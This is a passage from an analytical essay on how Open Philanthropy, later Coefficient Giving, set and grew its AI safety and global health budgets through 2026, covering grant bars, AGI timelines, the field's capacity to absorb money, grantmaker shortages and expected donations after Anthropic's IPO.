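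Alexander Berger discussed the departures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He was sorry to lose them but thought it was a good sign that other organisations could now support such work, in some cases with Coefficient Giving's money. He also admitted that people with short timelines had predicted recent AI progress much better than he had. For years he had half expected progress to slow down, but he now saw continued fast progress as the default.

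He felt Coefficient Giving increasingly lacked staff who could turn outside research into a plan for grants. He wrote that a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety research is still a long way from a funding plan. Berger described rebuilding an AI research team as a potential priority for 2026, to better inform the organisation's grantmaking.

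## How Open Philanthropy's AI budgets changed and the reasons it gave

A forecast can change Open Philanthropy's spending by changing its grant bar, the minimum good per dollar it must expect from a grant to approve it. In theory, the bar equals the good a dollar would do if the funder saved it for later grants. A shorter timeline lowers that value because the saved dollar is less likely to be useful. A larger fortune also lowers it, because a richer funder will have made its best later grants before it spends the saved dollar. When the bar falls, more grants meet it and spending rises.

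### The last dollar

If a funder always makes its best grants first, the last dollar it ever gives away does the least good. Each year, it should therefore make every grant that beats the last dollar and invest the rest. Because invested money grows but may lose its use, the exact comparison is

**bar today = growth of the dollar until year t × chance that money is still useful × good per dollar in year t**

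Suppose the best use of a saved dollar is a grant in ten years that does 1 unit of good per dollar. With a 5 percent annual return, a grant made today has to do 1.63 units of good per dollar to match saving if AGI never comes, 0.81 if the median forecast for AGI is ten years away, and 0.41 if it is five years away.

With logarithmic returns, the bar is inversely proportional to the year's spending. If the funder's fortune grows by half, the bar falls by a third. Shortening the median from 20 years to five raises the spending rate from 4.5 to 14.9 percent under the basic rule, which lowers the bar by 70 percent. But if good grants become more plentiful this year and not in later years, the funder spends more and the bar rises slightly. Whether the bar rose or fell therefore helps to show why a budget grew.

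In early 2021, Ajeya Cotra was trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. Open Philanthropy already had a rough answer for global health. It could give almost any sum directly to very poor people, and each dollar would do about 100 times as much good for them as for the average American because they were about 100 times poorer. Cotra wanted an equally scalable option for longtermist giving, and chose research to speed up the development of vaccines and antivirals for new pathogens, which might cut the wait for them from many months to a few weeks.

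She estimated that it would cost $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. She meant this to be conservative and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. Her next project was to imagine ten AI programmes that would each receive a tenth of the money.

The estimate didn't change the pace of grants. Open Philanthropy was already finding fewer longtermist grants above its bar than it wanted, so a more exact bar would have made little difference. But the estimate did show that longtermist work could absorb the whole fortune if necessary, which mattered for deciding how to divide money between causes. Cotra said the timelines research had a similar purpose. Open Philanthropy planned to expand towards its peak level of giving and wanted to know which causes should get most of the increase.

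She thought the best opportunities for AI spending would come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI, so she didn't expect spending to be a constant share of capital. Earlier than that, the field would know too little and have too few people to fund, and later there might be so much money that an extra dollar would add little. With her 2020 median of 2050, that period starts in 2040. With her 2022 median of 2040, it starts in 2030, and for someone who expects transformative AI in the early 2030s, it has already started. Changing the forecast by ten years therefore moves the whole period by ten years, which affects this year's budget more than the basic rule would suggest.

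### How Open Philanthropy set the bar in 2023

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. FTX had collapsed, leaving many projects without a funder, and shares in Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) described how his team set a new threshold for making grants.

Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, added some from funders linked to FTX, and sorted the list into tiers. They then worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5 percent annual return, they could spend about 8 percent of the starting capital a year for 20 years, or 5.5 percent for 50. After comparing several cut-offs, they agreed to fund everything in the top four tiers and some of the fifth.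 About 55 percent of the money they had granted in those 18 months would have met the new standard.

Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, so it was then about 4 percent of capital a year. He agreed that the ideal method would be to estimate the value of future grants and compare current grants with the least valuable of them. But he had seen several attempts at this "last-dollar" calculation and didn't trust any of them enough to override his informal judgement. Open Philanthropy instead planned to spend the money over 20 to 50 years.

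That winter also shows that changes in wealth can outweigh changes in timelines. In August 2022, Cotra had shortened her median timeline by a decade, which raises the spending rate by about half under a constant hazard. But Berger wrote in *Open Philanthropy: Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that available assets had fallen by half before recovering half of the loss. At the low point, spending half the capital at one and a half times the rate would give about three-quarters of the original budget, so the basic rule would have lowered spending even though AI seemed closer. Karnofsky nevertheless expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

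### The budgets from 2015 to 2026

No single series covers all of Open Philanthropy's AI giving. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists a grant of $1.2 million in August 2015. For the next few years, most of the available totals, several of which are collected in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, include other funders. For 2022, Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* gives only a total for all causes.

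Coefficient Giving's own figures are comparable from year to year starting in 2024. The second column below covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and the third covers only technical safety.

| Year | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical safety alone | Figures with a different scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | $1.2 million, a single grant |
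| 2016 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | – | – | $9 million, all AI safety funders |
| 2018 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | $40 million, all effective altruism funders |
| 2020 | – | – | $10–50 million, all work on AI risk (Ord's estimate) |
| 2021 | – | – | $80 million, Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants (Cook and Corlouer) |
| 2022 | – | – | Over $650 million, Open Philanthropy's grants to all causes |
| 2023 | – | – | – |
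| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million | $63.6 million, an outside count of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | Over $1 billion, all causes |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected, as of September | – | – |

The figures should not be compared across columns. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a figure well under half of Coefficient Giving's own, probably because it covers fewer kinds of grant. Comparing that outside figure with the 2026 one would suggest that AI giving grew sixteenfold in two years, whereas the funder's own figures show about sixfold growth.

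The figures are also commitments, so a grant that lasts several years presumably counts in full in the year it is approved. The recent grants that Coefficient Giving describes include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Grantees' spending in 2026 will therefore rise by less than the commitments.

### What the 2026 letter and post said

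In a March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger attributed the growth in technical safety funding mainly to better opportunities. He wrote that by early 2025, more capable AI had made safety experiments more practical. The field had previously lacked useful research directions, but its main shortages were now money and talent. The technical team published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approvals and made more than 200 grants that year. Berger also said the team had started slowly, so some of the growth from $46 million to $157 million was catching up.

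He thought AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, even though Good Ventures was eager to give faster and the AI boom seemed likely to create new philanthropists. If forced to choose, he would rather help start organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

Growth came sooner than that. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A separate $10 million grant will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

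The September post that reports these figures gives shorter timelines as its first reason for urgency in AI work and the prospect of new donors as its second. Its author, who leads the AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, said their own timelines had shortened but gave no dates or probabilities. They thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were far off. If so, the forecast mainly affects when Coefficient Giving makes these grants, and less often whether it makes them.

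The exception is a team under Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. In his letter, Berger traces the team to an early 2025 goal of being ready to respond quickly in that case. By March 2026, Zabel was hiring and sorting through possible projects. The other AI teams work by subject and hedge across early and late arrival dates. This arrangement resembles Dickens's rule of setting aside part of his money for each possible date, but Coefficient Giving has not published how much money the short-timelines team controls.

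### The billion dollars for GiveWell

The sharpest increase in 2026 was outside AI. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving promised $175 million to the programmes that GiveWell recommends, such as malaria nets and vaccination (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later, it raised the amount to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell had granted $418 million from all its donors in 2025. It expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

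According to the July announcement, Coefficient Giving's most important reason for giving more now is that it expects much more money in future, from Good Ventures and from others. Giving more now evens out spending over time and lets charities grow before the new money arrives. The announcement says that much of that money depends on "some extremely volatile assets" but doesn't name them. Berger's letter had already connected the expected surge in philanthropy to the AI boom, so the assets are very likely stakes in AI companies.

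The second reason is AI timelines. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health grants. A higher chance of transformative AI, or an earlier arrival, is therefore a reason to spend a fixed sum on global health sooner. The third reason is that Good Ventures has long wanted to give faster, and Coefficient Giving now defers more to that wish. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, have different AI timelines, but both supported the increase.

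Coefficient Giving publishes its bar for global health funding. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is equivalent to buying a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient Giving raised the bar to about 2,100x in 2023, when its assets were down, then lowered it to 2,000x in December 2025 and halved it to 1,000x in July 2026. The last change doubled how much it can spend per year of healthy life.

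A halved bar suggests that money or timelines, rather than better opportunities, were the main cause. GiveWell's own bar fell from 8 to 6 times its benchmark in 2026, while its yearly grants were on course to grow about 2.4-fold. If its opportunities hadn't otherwise changed, η would be only about a third, meaning that returns diminish slowly. Cook and Corlouer's estimate for AI safety research is equivalent to an η of 0.7. Coefficient Giving also thinks returns fall more slowly at GiveWell than in the rest of its own work, which helps to explain why a change in the bar moves so much money to or from GiveWell.

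Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell increase a one-off surge. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it describes faster spending in 2026 and 2027 and accepts that the expected money may never arrive.

### The spending rate against the models

Coefficient Giving publishes neither its funders' capital nor the share meant for AI, so its spending rate is uncertain. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's article *Open Philanthropy*, a weak source, puts the couple's wealth at $16 billion. Coefficient Giving says Good Ventures' available assets rose by about 50 percent between the end of 2023 and December 2025. If the couple's wealth rose by the same proportion, it reached $24 billion. In 2023, Karnofsky planned for 30 to 50 percent of the money to go to longtermist work, of which AI is the largest part.

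| Year | Assumed wealth | Rate if half is for AI | Rate if 30 percent is for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16 billion | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | $24 billion | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | $24 billion | 8.3% | 13.9% |

The 2024 rate was below the 4.5 percent that the basic rule gives for a 20-year median. The 2026 rate fits a median between five years, for which the rule gives 14.9 percent, and ten years, for which it gives 7.9 percent. It is at or above the 8 percent that Cook found when he allowed for uncertainty in all his inputs, but less than half of the 30 percent that Cook and Corlouer recommend at medium difficulty with AGI expected in eight years.

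These rates are overestimates because some of the money comes from other donors, who gave more than $200 million through Coefficient Giving in 2025, and because several large grants cover more than one year. But reserving part of the longtermist share for biosecurity would raise the rates, because it would leave less capital for AI.

Tuna and Moskovitz's commitment to give away their wealth within their lifetimes would have raised spending anyway, so a match with the models doesn't show that anyone at Coefficient Giving used them. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending this commitment required, and Tuna told Stanford PACS the same. A forty-year plan's first-year rate of 5.8 percent would be $0.9 billion on a $16 billion fortune. Good Ventures gave roughly $0.8 billion through Coefficient Giving in 2025, so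 on these figures it was close to a lifetime giving schedule that doesn't depend on any view about AGI.

The 2026 commitments go well beyond that. The commitments to AI, GiveWell and biosecurity (more than $150 million) total at least $2.15 billion, or 9 percent of a $24 billion fortune. A funder that kept giving that amount would run out of money in about 17 years. But nobody at Coefficient Giving has said that Good Ventures now has a 17-year horizon. The GiveWell money is also nearly half of the total.

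### How much timelines explain

Between 2024 and 2026, AI commitments grew about sixfold. If wealth grew by half and the spending rate stayed the same, the budget would have risen from $168 million to about $250 million. For shorter timelines to explain the rest under the basic rule, the spending rate would have to quadruple. A funder whose median in 2024 was 2040, as Cotra's had been two years earlier, would need a new median three to four years away. The September post says transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but not that this is more likely than not.

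Other causes of the increase are easier to see. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50 percent to over $1 billion. If those round figures are exact, giving outside the AI series grew by about 30 percent. At that pace, AI giving would have reached about $220 million, so roughly $130 million of the year's increase was specific to AI. More practical research and a large call for proposals, both described in the letter, explain that part well, at least in technical safety.

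In 2026, the budgets for other causes also grew quickly. The allocation to GiveWell rose by $825 million between December and July, while AI commitments are on course to exceed the previous year's by at least $650 million. Biosecurity commitments had already more than doubled by September, and Coefficient Giving nearly tripled the money for its Effective Giving & Careers fund. An AI forecast could explain all of these increases, but the only announcement that ranks the reasons puts expected money ahead of timelines.

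The timing supports that ranking. In December, Coefficient Giving said that $175 million for GiveWell would be a little over 10 percent of its 2026 giving, which implies a planned total of nearly $1.75 billion. It was therefore already planning large growth before the spring. In March, Berger was still unsure whether AI giving would rise dramatically. In July, Coefficient Giving wrote that its expectations of future money had changed a lot "in just a few months". None of the public statements describes a similarly large change in timelines over that period.

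Still, the September post puts timelines first for AI, and the person who runs the programme knows its decisions better than outsiders do. The two reasons are also hard to separate, because rapid AI progress both shortens forecasts and raises the value of AI companies. A fall in the value of AI companies, with forecasts unchanged, should slow AI grantmaking if expected money is the main cause, but not if timelines are.

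The AI grant bar would be better evidence, but Coefficient Giving hasn't published it. In 2023, Karnofsky said he could give little public detail because the bar referred to specific past grants. According to the September post, the AI team still expects to reject many good proposals, and the main limit on growth is a shortage of staff to investigate grants. The expected rejections might mean that the bar has stayed high while opportunities improved, or they might equally reflect the staff shortage.

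## Limits on how fast money can be put to use

A field's people, organisations and grantmakers limit how much money it can use well in a year, an amount called its absorptive capacity. Most of the spending models leave out this limit and assume that a funder can turn any sum into useful work as soon as it likes. If funders already want to spend more than the field's absorptive capacity, a shorter timeline will not make this year's money more useful.

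A funder can almost always spend more if it lowers its grant bar, so capacity is the amount of money the field can use at a given bar.

### What slows spending down

The first limit is the supply of founders, because a funder can't pay an organisation that nobody has started. Small early grants can produce more founders, but slowly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gives the example of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project that wanted to run a summer programme. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time.

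New organisations also need researchers. If they hire from the same small pool as everyone else, a grant moves researchers between organisations without adding any. Training programmes enlarge the pool, but a funder has to pay for them well before it needs the graduates.

An organisation can take on only as many newcomers as its managers can supervise. If it doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, half the staff will always have been there for less than a year. Some of the people it hires now will be able to supervise others in two or three years, so early hiring makes later hiring easier.

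By contrast, groups can buy computing resources quickly. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and for higher salaries to compete for talent. Both increase the money a group can use without adding staff. But an organisation that doubles everyone's pay spends twice as much on salaries without necessarily doing twice as much research, so growth in budgets can overstate growth in useful work.

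Finally, someone has to find and check the grants. A grantmaker can approve a renewal for a familiar organisation fairly quickly, but may spend months looking for a founder. The scarcest of these resources limits the rest, and which one is scarcest has changed several times since 2021.

### The funding overhang of 2021

Benjamin Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that effective altruism had a growing funding overhang, meaning more committed money than it could currently use well. He estimated that donors had committed $46 billion and that this sum had grown by 37 percent a year since 2015. The number of committed people had recently grown by only 10 to 20 percent a year. The community was giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the committed money.

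Todd illustrated the problem with numbers he called semi-made-up. He assumed donors would employ 30 percent of the community at $100,000 each and could spend 2 percent of their capital a year forever.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income from capital | $200 million | $1 billion |
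| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The calculation includes only people already in the community, although Todd noted that donors could also pay outsiders, such as academics. It also includes paper wealth. About $16.5 billion of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value, and that its founders couldn't sell much of their stake without crashing the price.

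Subtracting $16.5 billion from the 2021 column still leaves an overhang of $445 million a year. Yet after FTX failed, good projects struggled to find money. A large stock of capital doesn't help a grantee if its owners plan to spend it over several decades. In a note added to 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd wrote that talking about an overhang had probably been a mistake, because plentiful funding doesn't make fundraising easy.

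### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, aimed to learn how to give money away quickly. It opened in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future Fund*. Four months later, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI.

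| Method | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |

Regranting means giving other people a budget to make grants on the funder's behalf. The Fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff screened the grants they chose mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. One law student with a job offer from a law firm got an answer within 24 hours and went into biosecurity policy instead.

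The Fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting, but by June the regrantors had used less than a third of it, and over half of them had made no grants at all. Approvals were fast, so the delay must have come from finding projects or from getting busy people to look for them.

The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the Fund accepted 4 percent. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped that technology founders from outside their networks would start new projects, but few did. Three weeks is very little time for someone with a full-time job to plan an organisation, so I don't think this shows that such founders are rare. The call also took more than twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting.

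At that pace, the Fund would have given away about $400 million in a year, nearly as much as Todd's estimate for the whole community. It is harder to tell whether the Fund spent the money well. Its staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by dollar value, on their own judgement. They planned a fuller review for the autumn.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes the resignation letter, in which the staff wrote that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. Some grantees never received the money they were promised, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI).

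A sudden stop like this can reduce a field's capacity for a long time. An organisation that hired staff expecting a promised grant may have to lay them off, and others that see this have reason to grow more cautiously. A funder with secure money might have built more capacity, even by spending more slowly, than one that spent quickly but could lose its money.

### From shortage to surplus

Open Philanthropy raised its own funding bar after the collapse, but staff time still affected what it funded. Holden Karnofsky's guidance in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* allowed grants in the fifth tier, just below the main cut-off, if they didn't take long to investigate.

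*Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a post from this period, reported that grantmakers had for years had money left over after funding everything promising, but then, within a month or two, had more promising applicants than they could pay for. Its author was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth. The post also predicted that grants for training and recruitment would now make much less sense.

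Cutting training when money is tight is reasonable, but it can prolong the cycle because fewer researchers and managers will be ready when money returns. A funder that expects its wealth to recover should protect training programmes more than this year's budget alone would justify.

By 2026 money was plentiful again, and more donors seemed likely to follow.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued in May 2026 that the scarcest resource was now people to direct the money (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). He reported that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years. Most of that money depended on very few advisers who could find and check grants. He estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably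 move over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

Shorter timelines made funders want to give faster, but they also worsened the shortage of grantmakers by reducing how much money each one could move. Coefficient Giving's AI teams used to rely more on incoming proposals, but many of the gaps they saw had attracted no good applicants. They now spend more time deciding which organisations should exist and recruiting founders for them. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted, and the teams closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

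Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten objected in the comments. He had earlier asked Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, why charities that needed grantmakers couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. He named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes hires him and others as temporary grantmakers to distribute millions of dollars over a month or two. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this is easy and works, and that the Fund should stop if the work is so hard that temporary grantmakers do harm.

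Muehlhauser replied the next day, without discussing the five groups individually, that a good organisation might still lack money for several reasons:

- It may want more of its money from other funders, which is harder to find.
- It could use more money productively, but not above Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have gained room to grow since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
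- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

More grantmakers would help with the last two, but not much with the others. An organisation that wants independence from Coefficient Giving needs other donors. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found some in 2025, when it secured over $30 million from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A funder with too much money can also lower its bar to support projects that would otherwise fall below it.

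However, Alexander's examples show only that funders could place some money quickly, not where the next billion could go. Five grants of $10 million come to $50 million, which is less than the amount two new grantmakers would move in a year by Muehlhauser's lower estimate.

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, compared about 50 full-time AI safety grantmakers with roughly 1,400 people working in the field, or about 28 people per grantmaker. Many of them work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with people who could join the field if someone funded them. I agree, but nobody has a good estimate of how many such people there are.

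It is also hard to tell how scarce potential grantmakers are. Muehlhauser said Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, but a commenter later posted a rejection email that mentioned over 1,500 applicants. He explained that new graduates had done well in some of these jobs, but that his team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers, so a lack of managers accounts for part of the grantmaker shortage.

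In July, Aaron Scher raised the most useful doubt about the case for more grantmakers. He thought the case depended mainly on whether funders can successfully create their own grantees, and he had not seen enough evidence that they can. If they can't, some would-be grantmakers would do more good by starting or joining organisations themselves.

### Attempts to raise the limit

The quickest way to move more money is to spend less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving has removed some steps from its process, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Hazell commented in June that the field as a whole seemed to him to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Less scrutiny probably means more bad grants, but with so much money idle, a few more failures may do less harm than a year's delay.

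Larger grants also save staff time, since a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as much investigation as a $200,000 one. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is the biggest test so far. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July, only a month after the organisation was established. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain capacity, because the funder commits early but pays the full amount only if Resolution can use it. The certain part includes a small budget for regranting, so Resolution will also make some grants itself.

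At least at first, the $160 million grant to Resolution adds less new capacity than its size suggests. Resolution's founding team came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group, so its members were already working on AI safety. The grant may make them more productive, but the field grows only when Resolution hires people from outside it or other people fill the jobs its founding team left.

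In September, Coefficient Giving opened another programme, *Project Tailwind*, to find new founders. It invites people to propose ambitious AI safety initiatives, and the funder especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. The Future Fund's open call had a similar aim and mostly failed. Coefficient Giving can improve on that by recruiting people directly and giving them longer to plan. Smaller incubators such as Catalyze Impact, which recently introduced 11 new AI safety organisations, also help.

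### How much the field could use in four years

Fifty grantmakers who each move $30 million a year can place $1.5 billion. Suppose this is what the field can use well this year, and that its capacity then grows by a fixed share g each year. Over n years it can use

**total = $1.5 billion × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g**

For four years, this gives:

| Yearly growth | Used in year 4 | Total over four years | Staff with less than a year's experience |
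|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $6.0 billion | 0% |
| 25% | $2.9 billion | $8.6 billion | 20% |
| 50% | $5.1 billion | $12.2 billion | 33% |
| 100% | $12.0 billion | $22.5 billion | 50% |

The last column assumes that nobody leaves and that spending per person stays the same. Todd's estimates of yearly growth in people ranged from zero to 30 percent, with a central estimate of about 20 percent. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have recently grown much faster, but from a low base and partly through larger grants to existing organisations. Growth of 50 percent a year seems possible to me for a few years. Doubling every year would be very hard, because half the staff would always be new.

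If each grantmaker continues to grant $30 million a year, 50 percent annual growth requires about 170 grantmakers by the fourth year, and annual doubling requires 400. If each could grant $100 million a year, the present 50 could grant $5 billion, almost enough for the fourth year at 50 percent growth. That would still require enough founders and researchers to fund.

Whether these totals exceed the money available depends on which donors are counted. If Moskovitz and Tuna have $24 billion and set aside 30 to 50 percent for AI, that is between $7 billion and $12 billion. At 50 percent growth, the field could use all of it within four years. But Muehlhauser expects tens of billions more from other donors, and even a total of $30 billion would exceed what a field doubling every year could use. Much of the extra money would come from shares in AI companies such as Anthropic, and FTX shows the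 risk of counting such wealth too early.

### When capacity sets the rate

A funder's timeline determines its spending only while the amount it wants to give is below what the field can use. Under the basic rule with logarithmic returns and a 1 percent discount rate for other risks, the limit of $1.5 billion takes over once the field's funders together hold more than this:

| Median wait for AGI | Spending rate under the basic rule | Capital at which capacity becomes the limit |
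|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.5% | $34 billion |
| 10 years | 7.9% | $19 billion |
| 5 years | 14.9% | $10 billion |

With $12 billion, funders who expect AGI in ten years would want to give about $950 million this year, well within the limit. If they shortened their median forecast to five years, they would want to give $1.8 billion, and the last $300 million would have to go to grants below the bar. With $30 billion, they would reach the limit under either forecast, so shortening it would not change how much they could spend well this year.

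What funders should support depends partly on when they expect AGI. If the amount the field can use each year grew by 50 percent annually instead of 25 percent, the field could use an extra $3.5 billion over four years, but only $0.4 billion over two. Funders who expect AGI in four years or more therefore have good reason to pay for training, managers and new organisations now. Those who expect it in two years should put more into computing and into teams that can already use the money.

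This also weakens the usual argument for waiting. If the field's capacity grows only when someone funds it, a year's delay sets back all later growth by a year. At 50 percent annual growth, a funder with a four-year deadline who starts a year late gives up the $5.1 billion the field could have used in the final year, rather than the $1.5 billion it could use today.

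## How money expected from other donors changes the rate

The basic rule assumes that one funder pays for the whole cause. When several funders share it, the good a dollar does in a given year depends on what all of them spend that year, so each has to plan around the others. Trammell (2020) points out in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that a funder's own spending schedule will also change the schedules of the others.

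### Who pays for which years

Trammell models two funders who support the same cause and differ only in how heavily they discount the future. Each will eventually spend its whole budget on the cause, but can leave particular years for the other to fund. If they had the same discount rate, it wouldn't matter who paid when, as long as their combined spending followed the best schedule. If their rates differ even slightly, the impatient funder pays for all the early years and the patient one for all the later years.

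Different AGI timelines have the same effect, because the hazard rate is part of the discount rate. Suppose two funders have $10 billion each, logarithmic returns, a 5 percent investment return and a 1 percent discount rate for other risks. One has a median forecast of AGI in five years and the other in 20. Trammell's formulas then give:

| | Opening rate of the five-year funder | When its money runs out | When the 20-year funder starts |
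|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 14.9% | Never | At once, at 4.5% |
| Both fix their schedules at the same time | 19.3% | After 9.9 years | After 9.9 years |
| The five-year funder moves first | 23.9% | After 6.6 years | After 6.6 years |

Trammell also lets the funders watch each other and revise their plans. The last row shows the simplest stable outcome in that case. The five-year funder knows the patient funder will take over whenever its own money runs out, so it has little reason to make the money last. Yearly spending drops by half at the handover. By its own forecast, the patient funder has a 20 percent chance of giving nothing before AGI arrives.

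Both funders would prefer to smooth out that drop. Trammell shows that they can keep to a better arrangement if each threatens to go back to acting alone when the other breaks it, but they must be able to see each other's spending clearly.

He also considers an impatient funder that doubts the patient money will appear. It plans as if it were the only donor and starts at a rate of 14.9 percent. In this example, confidence in another donor's future giving therefore raises the starting rate from 15 to 24 percent without any change in timelines.

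### When more money is on the way

A patient funder waits because other donors are already funding the early years. If new donors are about to fund the later years, the early years are short of money, so even a patient funder may have reason to give now.

Jeff Kaufman made this argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism, and he expected them to have a lot of money soon. In December 2025, there was talk of valuing the company at $300 billion, and a prediction market's median date for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, was June 2027. Kaufman usually gives half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

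In his example, other donors will give $1 million to his preferred charity this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. If he gives it all this year, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 adds 9 percent to this year's funding but would add only 1 percent to next year's. With logarithmic returns, giving everything this year does 73 percent more good than splitting it, and nine times as much good as giving it all next year.

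For a donor too small to change the totals much, the general condition for giving now is

**(total giving next year / total giving this year)^η > (1 + r) × chance that money is still useful next year**

In Kaufman's example, the left side is 10 with logarithmic returns, while the right side is close to 1.

Kaufman listed the main weaknesses himself. Anthropic could fail, the IPO could take a long time, or the employees could prefer other causes. The employees' preferences matter for choosing grants as well as timing them. If Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support campaigns against AI companies, for example, their expected donations give a donor to those campaigns no reason to give sooner.

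Larger funders may also have acted on the same expectation. If they spend enough of their money earlier, this year and next year will be equally well funded, and a small donor gains nothing by giving sooner. Some of this has happened. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, quotes Alexander Berger saying in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly "because we want to spend faster in response to these trends."

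The argument also assumes that the charity can use more money this year. The argument was probably stronger in AI safety in 2025 than it is today, because grantmakers are now scarcer than money. Kaufman thought gifts that prepare organisations for later funding were especially valuable, and the case for those gifts has weakened less because the field still needs more capacity.

### How much Anthropic money to expect

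The IPO came seven months before the prediction market's median date. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires for a public share sale. It set a price of $83 a share on November 18, and trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. The offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, five times the figure Kaufman had used.

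Published estimates of the resulting charity differ in what they count:

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, December 2025 | Extra giving by staff, at a $300 billion valuation | Possibly billions |
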